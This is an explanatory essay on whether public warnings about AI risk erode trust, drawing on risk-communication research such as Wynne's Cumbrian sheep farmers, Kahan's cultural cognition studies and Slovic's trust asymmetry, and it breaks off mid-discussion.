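# Why AI safety messaging can erode public trust, and what communication research suggests

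## What does it mean to say that AI safety messaging erodes trust?

AI safety messaging consists of public statements that artificial intelligence is or may become dangerous, or that it needs safeguards. AI companies, researchers, campaign groups and governments all make such statements. Some concern present harms, which AI already causes or may soon cause, such as fraud, biased decisions and job loss. Others concern existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some journalists and technology executives think the warnings backfire by making people distrust the companies, the technology or the advocates of safety, and by weakening the case for safety policy. Scholars of risk communication, who study how people respond to information about hazards, have spent decades examining similar worries about nuclear power, genetically modified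 food and epidemics.

### Who issues the warnings

The best-known messages come from company leaders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a long essay on AI's risks and warned of job losses. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes a television advertisement that Anthropic ran. It opened on a burning house, then cut to a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and to rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. By September 2026, company warnings also included calls for a joint slowdown in AI progress.

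Independent researchers speak mostly through papers, surveys and joint statements. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Campaigners usually combine their warnings with a demand. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Governments also issue warnings. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Other safety messages are more modest,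 such as the line under ChatGPT's text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes.

That line, which a user reads every day, is a very different message from a television ad showing tombstones, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. The critics are mostly thinking of company leaders who talk about catastrophe.

### The complaint and a rival explanation

Gioino argues that Amodei makes the same mistake as Pan Am when he ties Anthropic to safety, because it leads the public to conclude that the whole AI industry is unsafe. By the 1930s, airlines kept mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might remind people of crashes, according to research by the historian Richard Popp. Pan Am abandoned this caution in the 1980s and advertised its own security at a time of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed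 Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. After that, the industry stopped using the word "safe".

The parallel is weak on the most important point, because Pan Am assured passengers that they were safe and a disaster contradicted it, whereas Amodei warns that AI may turn out to be dangerous. Gioino also took no measurements, but cites polls showing public unease and infers that the warnings helped cause it. An August 2026 article in Fast Company Middle East makes the same inference about the messaging of the biggest AI brands, based on an NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

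Some of the complaint comes from inside the industry. In a podcast interview, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, faulted AI companies for dwelling on extinction and job loss while failing to explain the benefits (summarised in Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, 2026). Combs (2026) reports in *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says* that Hannah Wong, who used to run OpenAI's communications, wants companies to show how their products improve lives and to stop writing long essays.

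*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from general psychology. People avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with information they can't relate to their own experience, so they should respond badly to talk of extinction. This is an inference from other fields, and it doesn't show that such talk erodes trust, because a person can turn away from a frightening message without thinking any worse of the sender.

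In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agrees with his critics that the public has a negative view of AI but denies that warnings are the main cause. He writes that people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest case. He thinks actually curing cancer would help, but a cheerful marketing campaign would not. Amodei is defending his own conduct, much as Altman is criticising a competitor's, and the polls are consistent with either explanation.

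### Trust, confidence and legitimacy

Risk researchers use "trust" to mean a willingness to rely on someone because one judges them competent, honest and well-meaning. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) adopts a standard definition in which trusting someone means accepting vulnerability because one expects well of them. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) lists sixteen qualities that researchers have linked to trust, from sympathy to predictability. Statistical studies of which answers go together reduce the list to two or three, which Eiser and White sum up as expertise, care for the public, and openness. A person can be trusted in one of these respects and not another. For example, someone may think that the head of an AI company understands the technology thoroughly and still suspect him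 of using a warning to sell it.

The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle also distinguish trust from confidence. Trust, in their narrower sense, rests on shared values (I expect you to act as I would), while confidence rests on past performance. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) tested the idea in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* on a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens and found that both trust and confidence affected people's willingness to accept electromagnetic fields, such as those in their own neighbourhood.

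Twyman and colleagues then tested the distinction in an experiment that asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking ecstasy. The students received advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures strayed from the true value by a standard deviation of 5%, the other's by 20%. A photograph and a short text presented each adviser as sharing the student's values or holding the opposite ones. The students saw the right answer after each of the first 16 estimates, but not after the next 16. In those later rounds, reliance on the more accurate adviser scored 0.61 when it was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation, on a scale where 0.5 meant equal reliance on both. Shared values also raised trust, separately from accuracy.

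Nobody can check a speaker's track record on forecasts of extinction, so listeners have to rely more on their judgment of the speaker's values and motives. Translated survey questions may also fail to distinguish trust from confidence. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food-safety report, points out that Dutch and German can each use one word for both.

Legitimacy is distinct from trust. It is the public's acceptance that a body has the right to make a rule, even among people who dislike the rule. A driver may think a speed limit foolish and the council that set it incompetent, yet still accept that the council was entitled to set it. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a 2026 article, treats perceived risk, trust and fairness as separate parts of the judgement that a risk is acceptable. On this account, trust matters most when some people bear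 a risk that others control. Most people are exposed to risks from AI that others control.

### Trust in whom, or in what?

A statement that "trust fell" is incomplete unless it specifies who or what people trust less. Four possibilities matter here: the speaker who issues the warning, the technology, the regulator (the public body that makes or enforces rules for AI), and the field of AI safety as a whole, meaning the researchers, organisations and advocates who work to make AI safe.

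People can trust the same organisation more for some jobs than for others. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company. People may trust its employees to develop safe medicines but be far less willing to accept them as regulators or sources of information about risk. An AI company that builds a model, warns about it and advises on the law that will govern it is in much the same position.

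The polls Gioino cites measure trust in different things. Quinnipiac asked about the technology itself and found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Gallup found a fall in trust in businesses' use of AI, which concerns the firms that deploy it. Neither figure measures trust in regulators or safety researchers, or whether people believe those who warn about AI. A candid warning could well lower trust in the technology while raising trust in the person who gave it.

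### The claim as a causal chain

The claim that AI safety messaging erodes trust has four stages, each of which needs its own evidence: a person encounters a safety message, infers a motive or forms an attitude, changes how much they trust someone or something, and changes their support for a policy.

To show that a warning makes people distrust the speaker's motives, researchers would have to show that people who encounter it ascribe worse motives to the speaker than similar people who do not. Alexander lists three motives that cynical commentators suggest companies may have: advertising how powerful their products are, drawing attention away from present harms, and seeking "regulatory capture", rules that would leave the market to a few large firms. He thinks all three explanations are false, but his list is not evidence of whether ordinary listeners believe them.

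Doubts about a source's motives may reflect people's existing dislike of a technology, rather than cause their distrust of the source. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, first measured what 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom thought of genetic modification. They then gave participants information attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source, and asked them to evaluate modified beer or yoghurt. The information hardly changed anyone's attitude. Existing attitudes to the technology shaped how far people trusted the source and what motives they saw in it. If AI works in the same way, people who dislike it will find a chief executive's warning cynical because they dislike AI, and changing the warning would not help.

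Other evidence on this step is mixed. Bearth and Siegrist cite studies in which hearing about the risks of nanotechnology lowered trust in industry leaders, and a study over time in which media reports on the risks of modified food did not change trust in regulators. They call the conflict puzzling, but it may arise partly because the studies asked about trust in different groups.

The last step, from lower trust to a change in support for policy, could go in either direction, since a person who distrusts AI companies may want stricter rules for them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. To show that a message changes support for policy by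 changing trust, a study would also have to measure trust, and preferably manipulate it.

### What polls and experiments can show

A poll measures what people say on a given date. Repeated with the same wording on comparable samples, it can show a trend, and it can compare young people with old or users with non-users. Eiser and White call a person's general level of trust "baseline trust" and the change that a new piece of information produces "marginal trust". Polls measure baseline trust well, but the claim that safety messaging erodes trust is about marginal trust. A change between polls is hard to attribute to that messaging because, over any given year, the public hears about cheating, energy use and lost jobs as well as extinction. Asking people whether they remember the warnings does not solve the problem, since those who already distrust AI may pay more attention to them. Siegrist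 (2021) reviewed research on trust and risk in *Trust and Risk Perception*, found that most studies use surveys, which reveal little about causes, and called for more experiments.

What people say may also differ from what they do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that Britons told pollsters they distrusted all sorts of institutions but kept drinking the tap water and asking for operations. Similarly, use of AI is climbing while stated trust in it stays low. But O'Neill adds that where people cannot opt out, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or distrust. This applies to employees who have to use an AI system their firm has installed.

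A survey experiment uses random assignment to test whether a message changes trust. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly assigned, half to read a company's warning and half to read a neutral text of the same length. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics and prior dislike of AI. If 40% of those who read the warning then say they trust the company, against 46% of the others, the best estimate is that the warning reduced the share who trust it by six percentage points. With groups of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

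The result would hold only for one text, read once, by people who answered minutes later and saw no competing messages. It would not show the effect of ten years of such warnings. It also would not prove that suspicion of the company's motives reduced trust, because the experiment randomized who read the warning, not who became suspicious. To test that explanation, researchers can vary the grounds for suspicion, for instance by attributing the same words to a company for half the readers and to a university for the rest.

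### When less trust is the right result

Even if an experiment found a drop in trust, that drop might not be a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or body being trusted. Trust is warranted when that person or body is trustworthy. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejected more trust as a goal, recalling the people who had placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She said the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". On her account, whether to trust someone also depends on the task. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, an article on mental health apps, illustrates this with a physician who deserves trust to give an injection but not to repair a car.

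High trust can do harm. Bearth and Siegrist describe a review of research on floods and earthquakes in which people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take their own precautions. They also object to the "trust deficit model", their name for treating any fall in public trust as a defect in the public. The name echoes the older deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge. They argue that communicators who fear for their standing become defensive, and that the public may be better served by learning scepticism than by being urged to trust the approved source.

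By this standard, if a chatbot makes mistakes, a user who reads a warning about them and then relies on the chatbot less has responded as intended. Distrust of a speaker should also be checked against whether the speaker is trustworthy. O'Neill's lectures mention both the shepherd boy who cried wolf and Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess. Nobody believed the warnings of either, and a poll of their listeners would have found equally low trust in both, even though the boy had earned his disbelief with false alarms and Cassandra was telling the truth.

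## Would people agree with experts about AI risk if they knew more?

According to the deficit model, people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge. If that is right, informing them should bring agreement. Applied to AI, the model implies that people who are unconcerned about the risk of catastrophe don't yet understand the argument for it, and that people who fear AI don't yet understand how it works or what it can do for them. Research on older controversies suggests that knowledge does affect opinion, but usually only a little, and not always in the direction experts expect.

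### Where the idea came from

In 1983 the American researcher Jon Miller proposed that a scientifically literate person should know basic scientific terms, understand how scientists work and be able to follow policy questions about science. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) recounts that most American adults did not meet this standard. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, endorsed *The public understanding of science*, a report on the same worry about low scientific literacy by a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. According to the report, scientists had a duty to communicate with the public. Jane Gregory, who studies science communication, writes that it led to a national committee that set up a science book prize and a grant scheme.

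Critics came to treat the Bodmer report as the deficit model's founding text, a reading that Nerlich (2017) disputes in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*. She quotes Bodmer's group as saying that wider understanding would improve public decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". She also reproduces a passage that supports the critics' reading, in which the group noted that people who knew more science gave more support to basic research, and concluded that scientists should explain its value better. Nerlich traces the name "deficit model" to a draft paper that the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote to attack the idea, for a workshop in May 1988, and it is easier to find people accused of holding the model than people who profess it.

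The critics largely won the argument in British policy. In 2000 a House of Lords committee recommended that scientific institutions make openness and dialogue part of their decision-making, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003). An editorial in Times Higher Education welcomed the change, arguing that scientists had as much to learn as to communicate. When the Royal Society revisited the Bodmer report in 2026, it found that public engagement had shifted dramatically towards two-way dialogue, but that many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant.

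### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Wynne's own evidence came from the Lake District in north-west England. Hill farmers there raise lambs each spring and have to sell them by autumn, before the scarce valley grass runs out. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills. Wynne's 1992 article, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, draws on long interviews with the farmers and describes what officials told them and how they reacted.

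Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. But on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found Cumbrian lamb with radioactive caesium 50% above the official limit, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 20 June the minister banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Officials said the ban would last about three weeks, which the farmers could bear because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

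The forecast was wrong because the scientists had based it on the wrong kind of soil. They had studied alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so they expected lambs to eat contaminated grass once and then recover. But the soil of the Cumbrian hills is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes back through the roots into the grass, which the lambs then eat. The scientists kept predicting an early fall in contamination and advised farmers to hold on to their animals. Some who did lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

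The farmers did not know the chemistry of caesium, but they knew things that the scientists needed and didn't ask about. When officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, one farmer told Wynne that this would reduce the valley to a desert within days. Scientists also tested whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium by spreading it on plots and fencing sheep onto them. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

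The scientists then lost credibility on a question where they had better evidence. The restricted area was close to Sellafield, a huge nuclear site with a record of secrecy, especially about a 1957 reactor fire. Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from there. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes identified Chernobyl as the source. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about 1957. They also pointed out that the same experts had been equally confident about the three weeks. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

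The farmers also came to believe official statements less as they learned more about the science. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test, and the inspector measured them again and got the number down to three. Watching such work showed the farmers how much judgement went into figures that officials announced as certain. A farmers' union representative told Wynne: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

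The farmers' case is a strong counterexample to the claim that distrust must come from ignorance, since the most damaging gap in knowledge was on the experts' side. It is weaker support for a general theory of trust, because interviews after the event cannot separate the effect of overconfident advice from the effects of lost income or of thirty years beside Sellafield. Wynne thinks the deeper cause was a threat to the farmers' identity as specialists in their own trade. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether that explanation was necessary.

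### What 193 surveys found

If the deficit model were right, people who know more science should think better of it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this by pooling 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys quizzed people on textbook facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and asked their opinions of science in general or of particular technologies. For each survey the researchers estimated how strongly quiz scores predicted favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

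The average standardised coefficient was 0.08, meaning that someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had, on average, an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Knowledge therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. Though weak, the relationship varied little between countries, and it held when the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed.

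The link between knowledge and attitudes varied more by subject than by country. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole with a coefficient of 0.14, but it was practically unrelated to attitudes to genetically modified food and had a slightly negative relationship with attitudes to environmental science. Scores on a biology and genetics quiz were a better predictor of attitudes to modified food. Knowledge seems to matter more when it bears directly on the disputed issue, so a general computing course may do little to change anyone's view of AI risk.

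Allum and colleagues did not claim that knowledge caused the attitudes. People may learn about science because they already like it. They concluded that the saying "to know science is to love it" contains at least a grain of truth. That isn't enough to establish the deficit model, but it is more than some of the model's critics accept.

### How knowledge can widen a disagreement

An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried. They should have been more worried if the public underrates climate change because it can't follow the science. The Cultural Cognition Project,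 Kahan's research group at Yale, reported that people with less concern about climate change got 12.6 of 22 questions right on average, and people with more concern got 12.3.

People's ratings of climate change risk differed far more by values than by test scores. Hierarchical individualists, Kahan and his co-authors' term for people who respect social rank and dislike collective interference in private decisions, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who want less ranking and more collective provision for people's needs, rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among their highest scorers, and the same was true when the researchers asked about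 nuclear power.

Their explanation is that people have a social reason to adopt their own group's beliefs. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect that person's friendships. Kahan and his co-authors imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who frets about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax. Colleagues might turn away from either of them. People who are good with evidence can find more of it to support their group's beliefs and explain away the rest. Kahan and his co-authors call this tendency to form beliefs that fit one's group cultural cognition.

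They offered the explanation as provisional, and a survey taken at one time cannot prove it. The correlations are also small compared with the gap of more than four points between the two worldviews, so knowledge added only a little to an existing division. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that knowledge helps people work out where they stand. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which better-informed people held more consistent attitudes, and people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were often strongly for or against it.

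An earlier experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Unlike climate change, nanotechnology was a subject most people had barely heard of. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gave about 1,500 Americans a short definition of it. Another 350 or so read the same definition plus one paragraph on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view.

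| Average score | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The balanced information did not change the overall average, but it opened a gap between people with different values. Each shift was small, about a sixth of a point. Few people of each worldview read the two paragraphs, and the researchers used a lenient statistical test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information does not necessarily bring people's views closer, but weaker evidence of how much it divides them.

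It also showed how ordinary polls can mislead. Among people who had received only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to explain. People who worry less about risk and like technology had probably sought out the subject early. The gap therefore doesn't show that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more, as optimists had inferred. Kahan said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that earlier polls had been "confusing cause with effect". The same doubt applies to any poll in which people who know or use AI like it better than people who don't.

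### What information can change

Some researchers now think that criticism of the deficit model has gone too far. In a 2026 commentary, *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo point out that the evidence against the model concerns only the weak relationship between textbook knowledge and a favourable view of science, which does not mean that telling people things is useless. They argue that well-designed one-way messages can change beliefs and feelings if they cover risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the listener is able to do, and whether the speaker deserves trust. Yeo had earlier co-written *The lure of rationality*, one of the better-known critiques of the model.

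Experiments on climate change partly support them. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) found that few Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and that reading an explanation of about 400 words made people more willing to accept that warming is happening. The explanation described a mechanism and answered a question that a doubtful reader might have.

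In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told some of their more than 10,000 participants how many climate scientists agree. The message corrected many people's estimates of the consensus and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not directly increase support for public action. Campaigners who hope an alarming statistic will produce votes for regulation are relying on an effect that this message did not directly have.

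This doesn't conflict with Wynne or Kahan. People can use a fact to correct a particular mistake without changing their values or their opinion of whoever supplied it. For example, nobody gave the Cumbrian farmers accurate information about peat, but they would have welcomed it.

### Why scientists keep the model

Simis and colleagues suggest four reasons why the deficit model survives among scientists. Scientists are trained to change their minds when the evidence changes, so they expect the same of everyone else. Few graduate programmes in the natural sciences teach them anything about communication. Many think of the public as a single group of outsiders who are ignorant by definition. The model also suits policymakers, because teaching people more science is simpler than dealing with values, trust and local history.

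Their data support only part of this. They surveyed scientists at one large American research university about how the public forms its opinion of nanotechnology. Scientists who thought well of the social sciences were less likely to attribute the public's attitudes to a lack of knowledge. This is a correlation from one campus, about one technology. They also acknowledge the irony that their remedy, requiring natural scientists to take social science courses in the hope that exposure to the evidence will convert them, is itself deficit-model thinking.

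AI researchers have much the same training as other scientists, and many of them face an audience that has not read the technical arguments, so it would be surprising if they were immune to the deficit model. But Simis and colleagues did not study AI researchers, and it is unknown how widely people who work on AI safety hold the model.

### Which AI messages assume a deficit?

A message can inform people without relying on the deficit model, which assumes that ignorance is the whole problem. ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes gives users a fact they can act on immediately, whatever their opinion of AI. A long essay on catastrophic risk relies more on the deficit model if its writer expects readers who follow the argument to share the alarm. So does a campaign whose organizers expect that quoting researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction will win support for a pause.

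AI's advocates also assume that the public would agree with them if it knew more. Sam Altman's complaint that AI companies have failed to explain the benefits implies that people would be friendlier to AI if they had heard about them. The nanotechnology experiment gives both sides reason for doubt, because its participants read about benefits and risks together and their average opinion did not change.

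Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed*, extends the criticism to AI literacy courses, which teach people how AI works and how to use it. He describes institutions where senior academics decide the content among themselves, deliver it in workshops and judge the result by attendance. Nobody asks the staff what worries them or what they have learned for themselves. He compares this with Cumbria and says a nurse who uses an AI diagnostic tool understands clinical judgement in a way the tool's developers do not.

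The comparison works well for present harms, because nurses, teachers and benefit claimants see how a system behaves in their own setting, just as the farmers saw how sheep behave on a hill. It works less well for existential risk, because nobody has everyday experience of an existential catastrophe. Illingworth is also writing as an advocate. He says that science communication discredited the deficit model forty years ago, but Wynne had not yet named it then. He also gives no figures showing that the courses he criticises fail to change what people understand.

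*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) combined data from many countries with six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. AI seemed magical to people who understood little about it, and their awe made it attractive. A higher opinion of AI's abilities or ethics did not explain the result. On its face, this finding is encouraging for those who want the public to be more careful.

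The study was about willingness to use AI, however, so it does not show that better-informed people agree with experts about danger. Someone who has never thought about extinction may avoid a chatbot because it seems unimpressive, and someone who uses one all day may still favour strict laws. To find out whether knowledge brings agreement about AI risk, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how AI systems work and how they might fail, then ask about particular risks and policy.

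### When the experts disagree

The deficit model only works if experts share a view that the public could come to agree with. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but experts have no comparable agreement on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. A member of the public who learned everything these researchers know could still put the chance above or below 10%.

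An accurate message about expert opinion would therefore have to describe a spread of estimates. It could still correct a real mistake, such as the belief that only cranks or salesmen take the danger seriously, but it could not settle which estimate people should adopt. Cultural cognition suggests that many would favor the estimates of experts who share their values. Kahan and his co-authors recommend using communicators from varied backgrounds because of this tendency, which helps the same facts reach everybody when experts agree. But if experts disagree, the tendency may lead groups with different values to adopt different estimates while each truthfully says it is following the science.

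Some disagreement would remain even if the forecasts converged. Two people who both accept a 10% chance of disaster may disagree about whether it justifies delaying a cancer treatment, or about who should be allowed to take the risk. Technical training doesn't settle these questions, and a speaker who assumes people oppose a pause because they don't understand the risk is mistaking a difference in values for a lack of knowledge.

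Experts can be open about their disagreements. In Cumbria, scientists presented a forecast as settled when it depended on an untested assumption about soil, and farmers were then less willing to believe the scientists' next claim. An AI researcher who presents one estimate of the chance of extinction as the field's consensus risks losing trust in the same way, since listeners can easily find an equally qualified researcher who rejects it.

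## Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

One failed forecast did much to turn the Cumbrian farmers against government scientists, who had no comparably quick way to win them back. Risk researchers have a hypothesis, called trust asymmetry, that bad news lowers trust more than equally strong good news raises it. If this holds for AI, companies could lose trust after a few serious incidents and struggle to regain it even with years of good conduct. The implications for people who warn about AI are less clear, because a warning about a technology is not bad news about the person who gives it.

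### News from an imaginary power plant

The best-known evidence comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Psychologist Paul Slovic and three colleagues gave 103 college students 45 short pieces of invented news, 26 good and 19 bad, about a nuclear power plant in their community. The students judged whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much, up to seven points. Some items were opposites, such as a report that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments and another that its record keeping was poor.

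Slovic published only the share of students who chose the strongest possible answer. Eiser and White describe a later analysis of all the answers, in which the bad items lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Bad news therefore had about one and a half times the effect of good news.

The items also differed greatly in how much they affected trust. News that someone had falsified records did the most damage, followed by employees drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and an official's lie to the government. A serious accident that staff brought under control was among the least damaging of the bad items. Among the good items, news that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and five years without problems ranked only about halfway down. The students apparently cared more about deceit,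 neglect and outside control than about whether something had gone wrong.

The study is limited because the students were predicting how their trust would change in response to hypothetical events at a plant. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of items, since it is hard to think of a good deed that is as extraordinary as falsifying safety records.

### Why bad news might count for more

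Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is usually vague. He asked, for example, how many positive events one day of safe operation counts as. People also give bad news more weight once they notice it, and they find its sources more credible than sources of good news. Distrust then sustains itself, because people who distrust a plant's managers interpret later events in that light and avoid the contact that might change their minds. Slovic saw the resulting conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust. Like the critics of the deficit model, he did not attribute them to public ignorance or irrationality.

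Another reason, from research on how people judge one another, is that bad behaviour seems to reveal more about character than good behaviour does. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, a review article, a helpful act may serve an ulterior purpose or merely meet social expectations, while a harmful act goes against those expectations. By this reasoning, a company earns little credit for publishing a safety policy, which might just be good public relations, but loses a lot if it secretly breaks one.

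Trust could be easier to lose than to gain even if people have no bias. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that someone who trusts a machine expects its recommendations to be close to the truth, so one large error is enough to make them doubt the machine. Someone who distrusts the machine expects erratic recommendations, some of which will be right by luck, so an accurate one gives them little reason to change their mind.

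Slovic's reason about messengers is the most relevant to AI warnings. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001) tested a version of it in three studies in *Better Negative than Positive?*. People trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk, however credible the source was. Their confidence grew with the size of the reported danger. They also had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in tests that found it harmless.

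Trust in a finding is not quite the same as trust in the person who reports it. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, a 2015 series of experiments with North American participants, found that people judged sources of information about threats to be more competent. The proposed explanation is that people tend to believe reports of danger because ignoring a real threat usually does more harm than heeding a false one.

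Still, people may have a sensible reason to doubt reassuring research, because a study that finds no harm may have missed it. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) separated whether a message was alarming or reassuring from how definite it was, in an experiment on food additives with 235 people. Participants still trusted the alarming messages more, but only those who already had a negative attitude distrusted the reassuring ones. In a second experiment, 252 people read about a vitamin, an additive with a good reputation. They had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing attitude, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did.

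### How existing attitudes can look like asymmetry

The vitamin result suggests another explanation for Slovic's finding. People may give more weight to any news that confirms what they already think. If most people dislike a technology, bad news about it will have a larger average effect than good news, even if nobody is especially sensitive to bad news.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 people dislike a technology and 20 like it, and that news changes a person's trust by two points if it agrees with their attitude and by one point if it conflicts. A bad report then lowers average trust by 1.8 points, and a good report raises it by only 1.2. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that trust is easier to lose than to gain. If 80 people liked the technology and 20 disliked it, the same researcher would conclude the opposite.

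To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to study people with different attitudes separately. If bad news is stronger in itself, it should outweigh good news among supporters and the undecided as well as opponents. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) took this approach in *New Information and Social Trust*, using two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. Both the kind of news and people's earlier trust in the industry made a difference. People who distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people also found bad news more informative than good news, and they found it more informative than trusting people did.

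In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) applied Slovic's method to genetically modified food with 396 people in Britain. A MORI survey from the same period, reported in Ipsos' *GM Food*, found 36% of the public against such food, 13% in favour and 39% neither for nor against. As in Slovic's study, bad events affected trust more than good ones overall. People with clear views for or against the food mostly interpreted the events to suit those views, but bad events still affected people in the middle more than good ones did.

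Confirmation therefore explains much of the apparent asymmetry, but probably not all of it. The remaining asymmetry may matter politically because both sides of a dispute hope to persuade the people in the middle.

### Which industry, and what kind of news

Slovic's students were judging an industry with a poor reputation. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) took 12 pieces of news, half good and half bad, and attributed them either to nuclear power or to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect on trust for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals.

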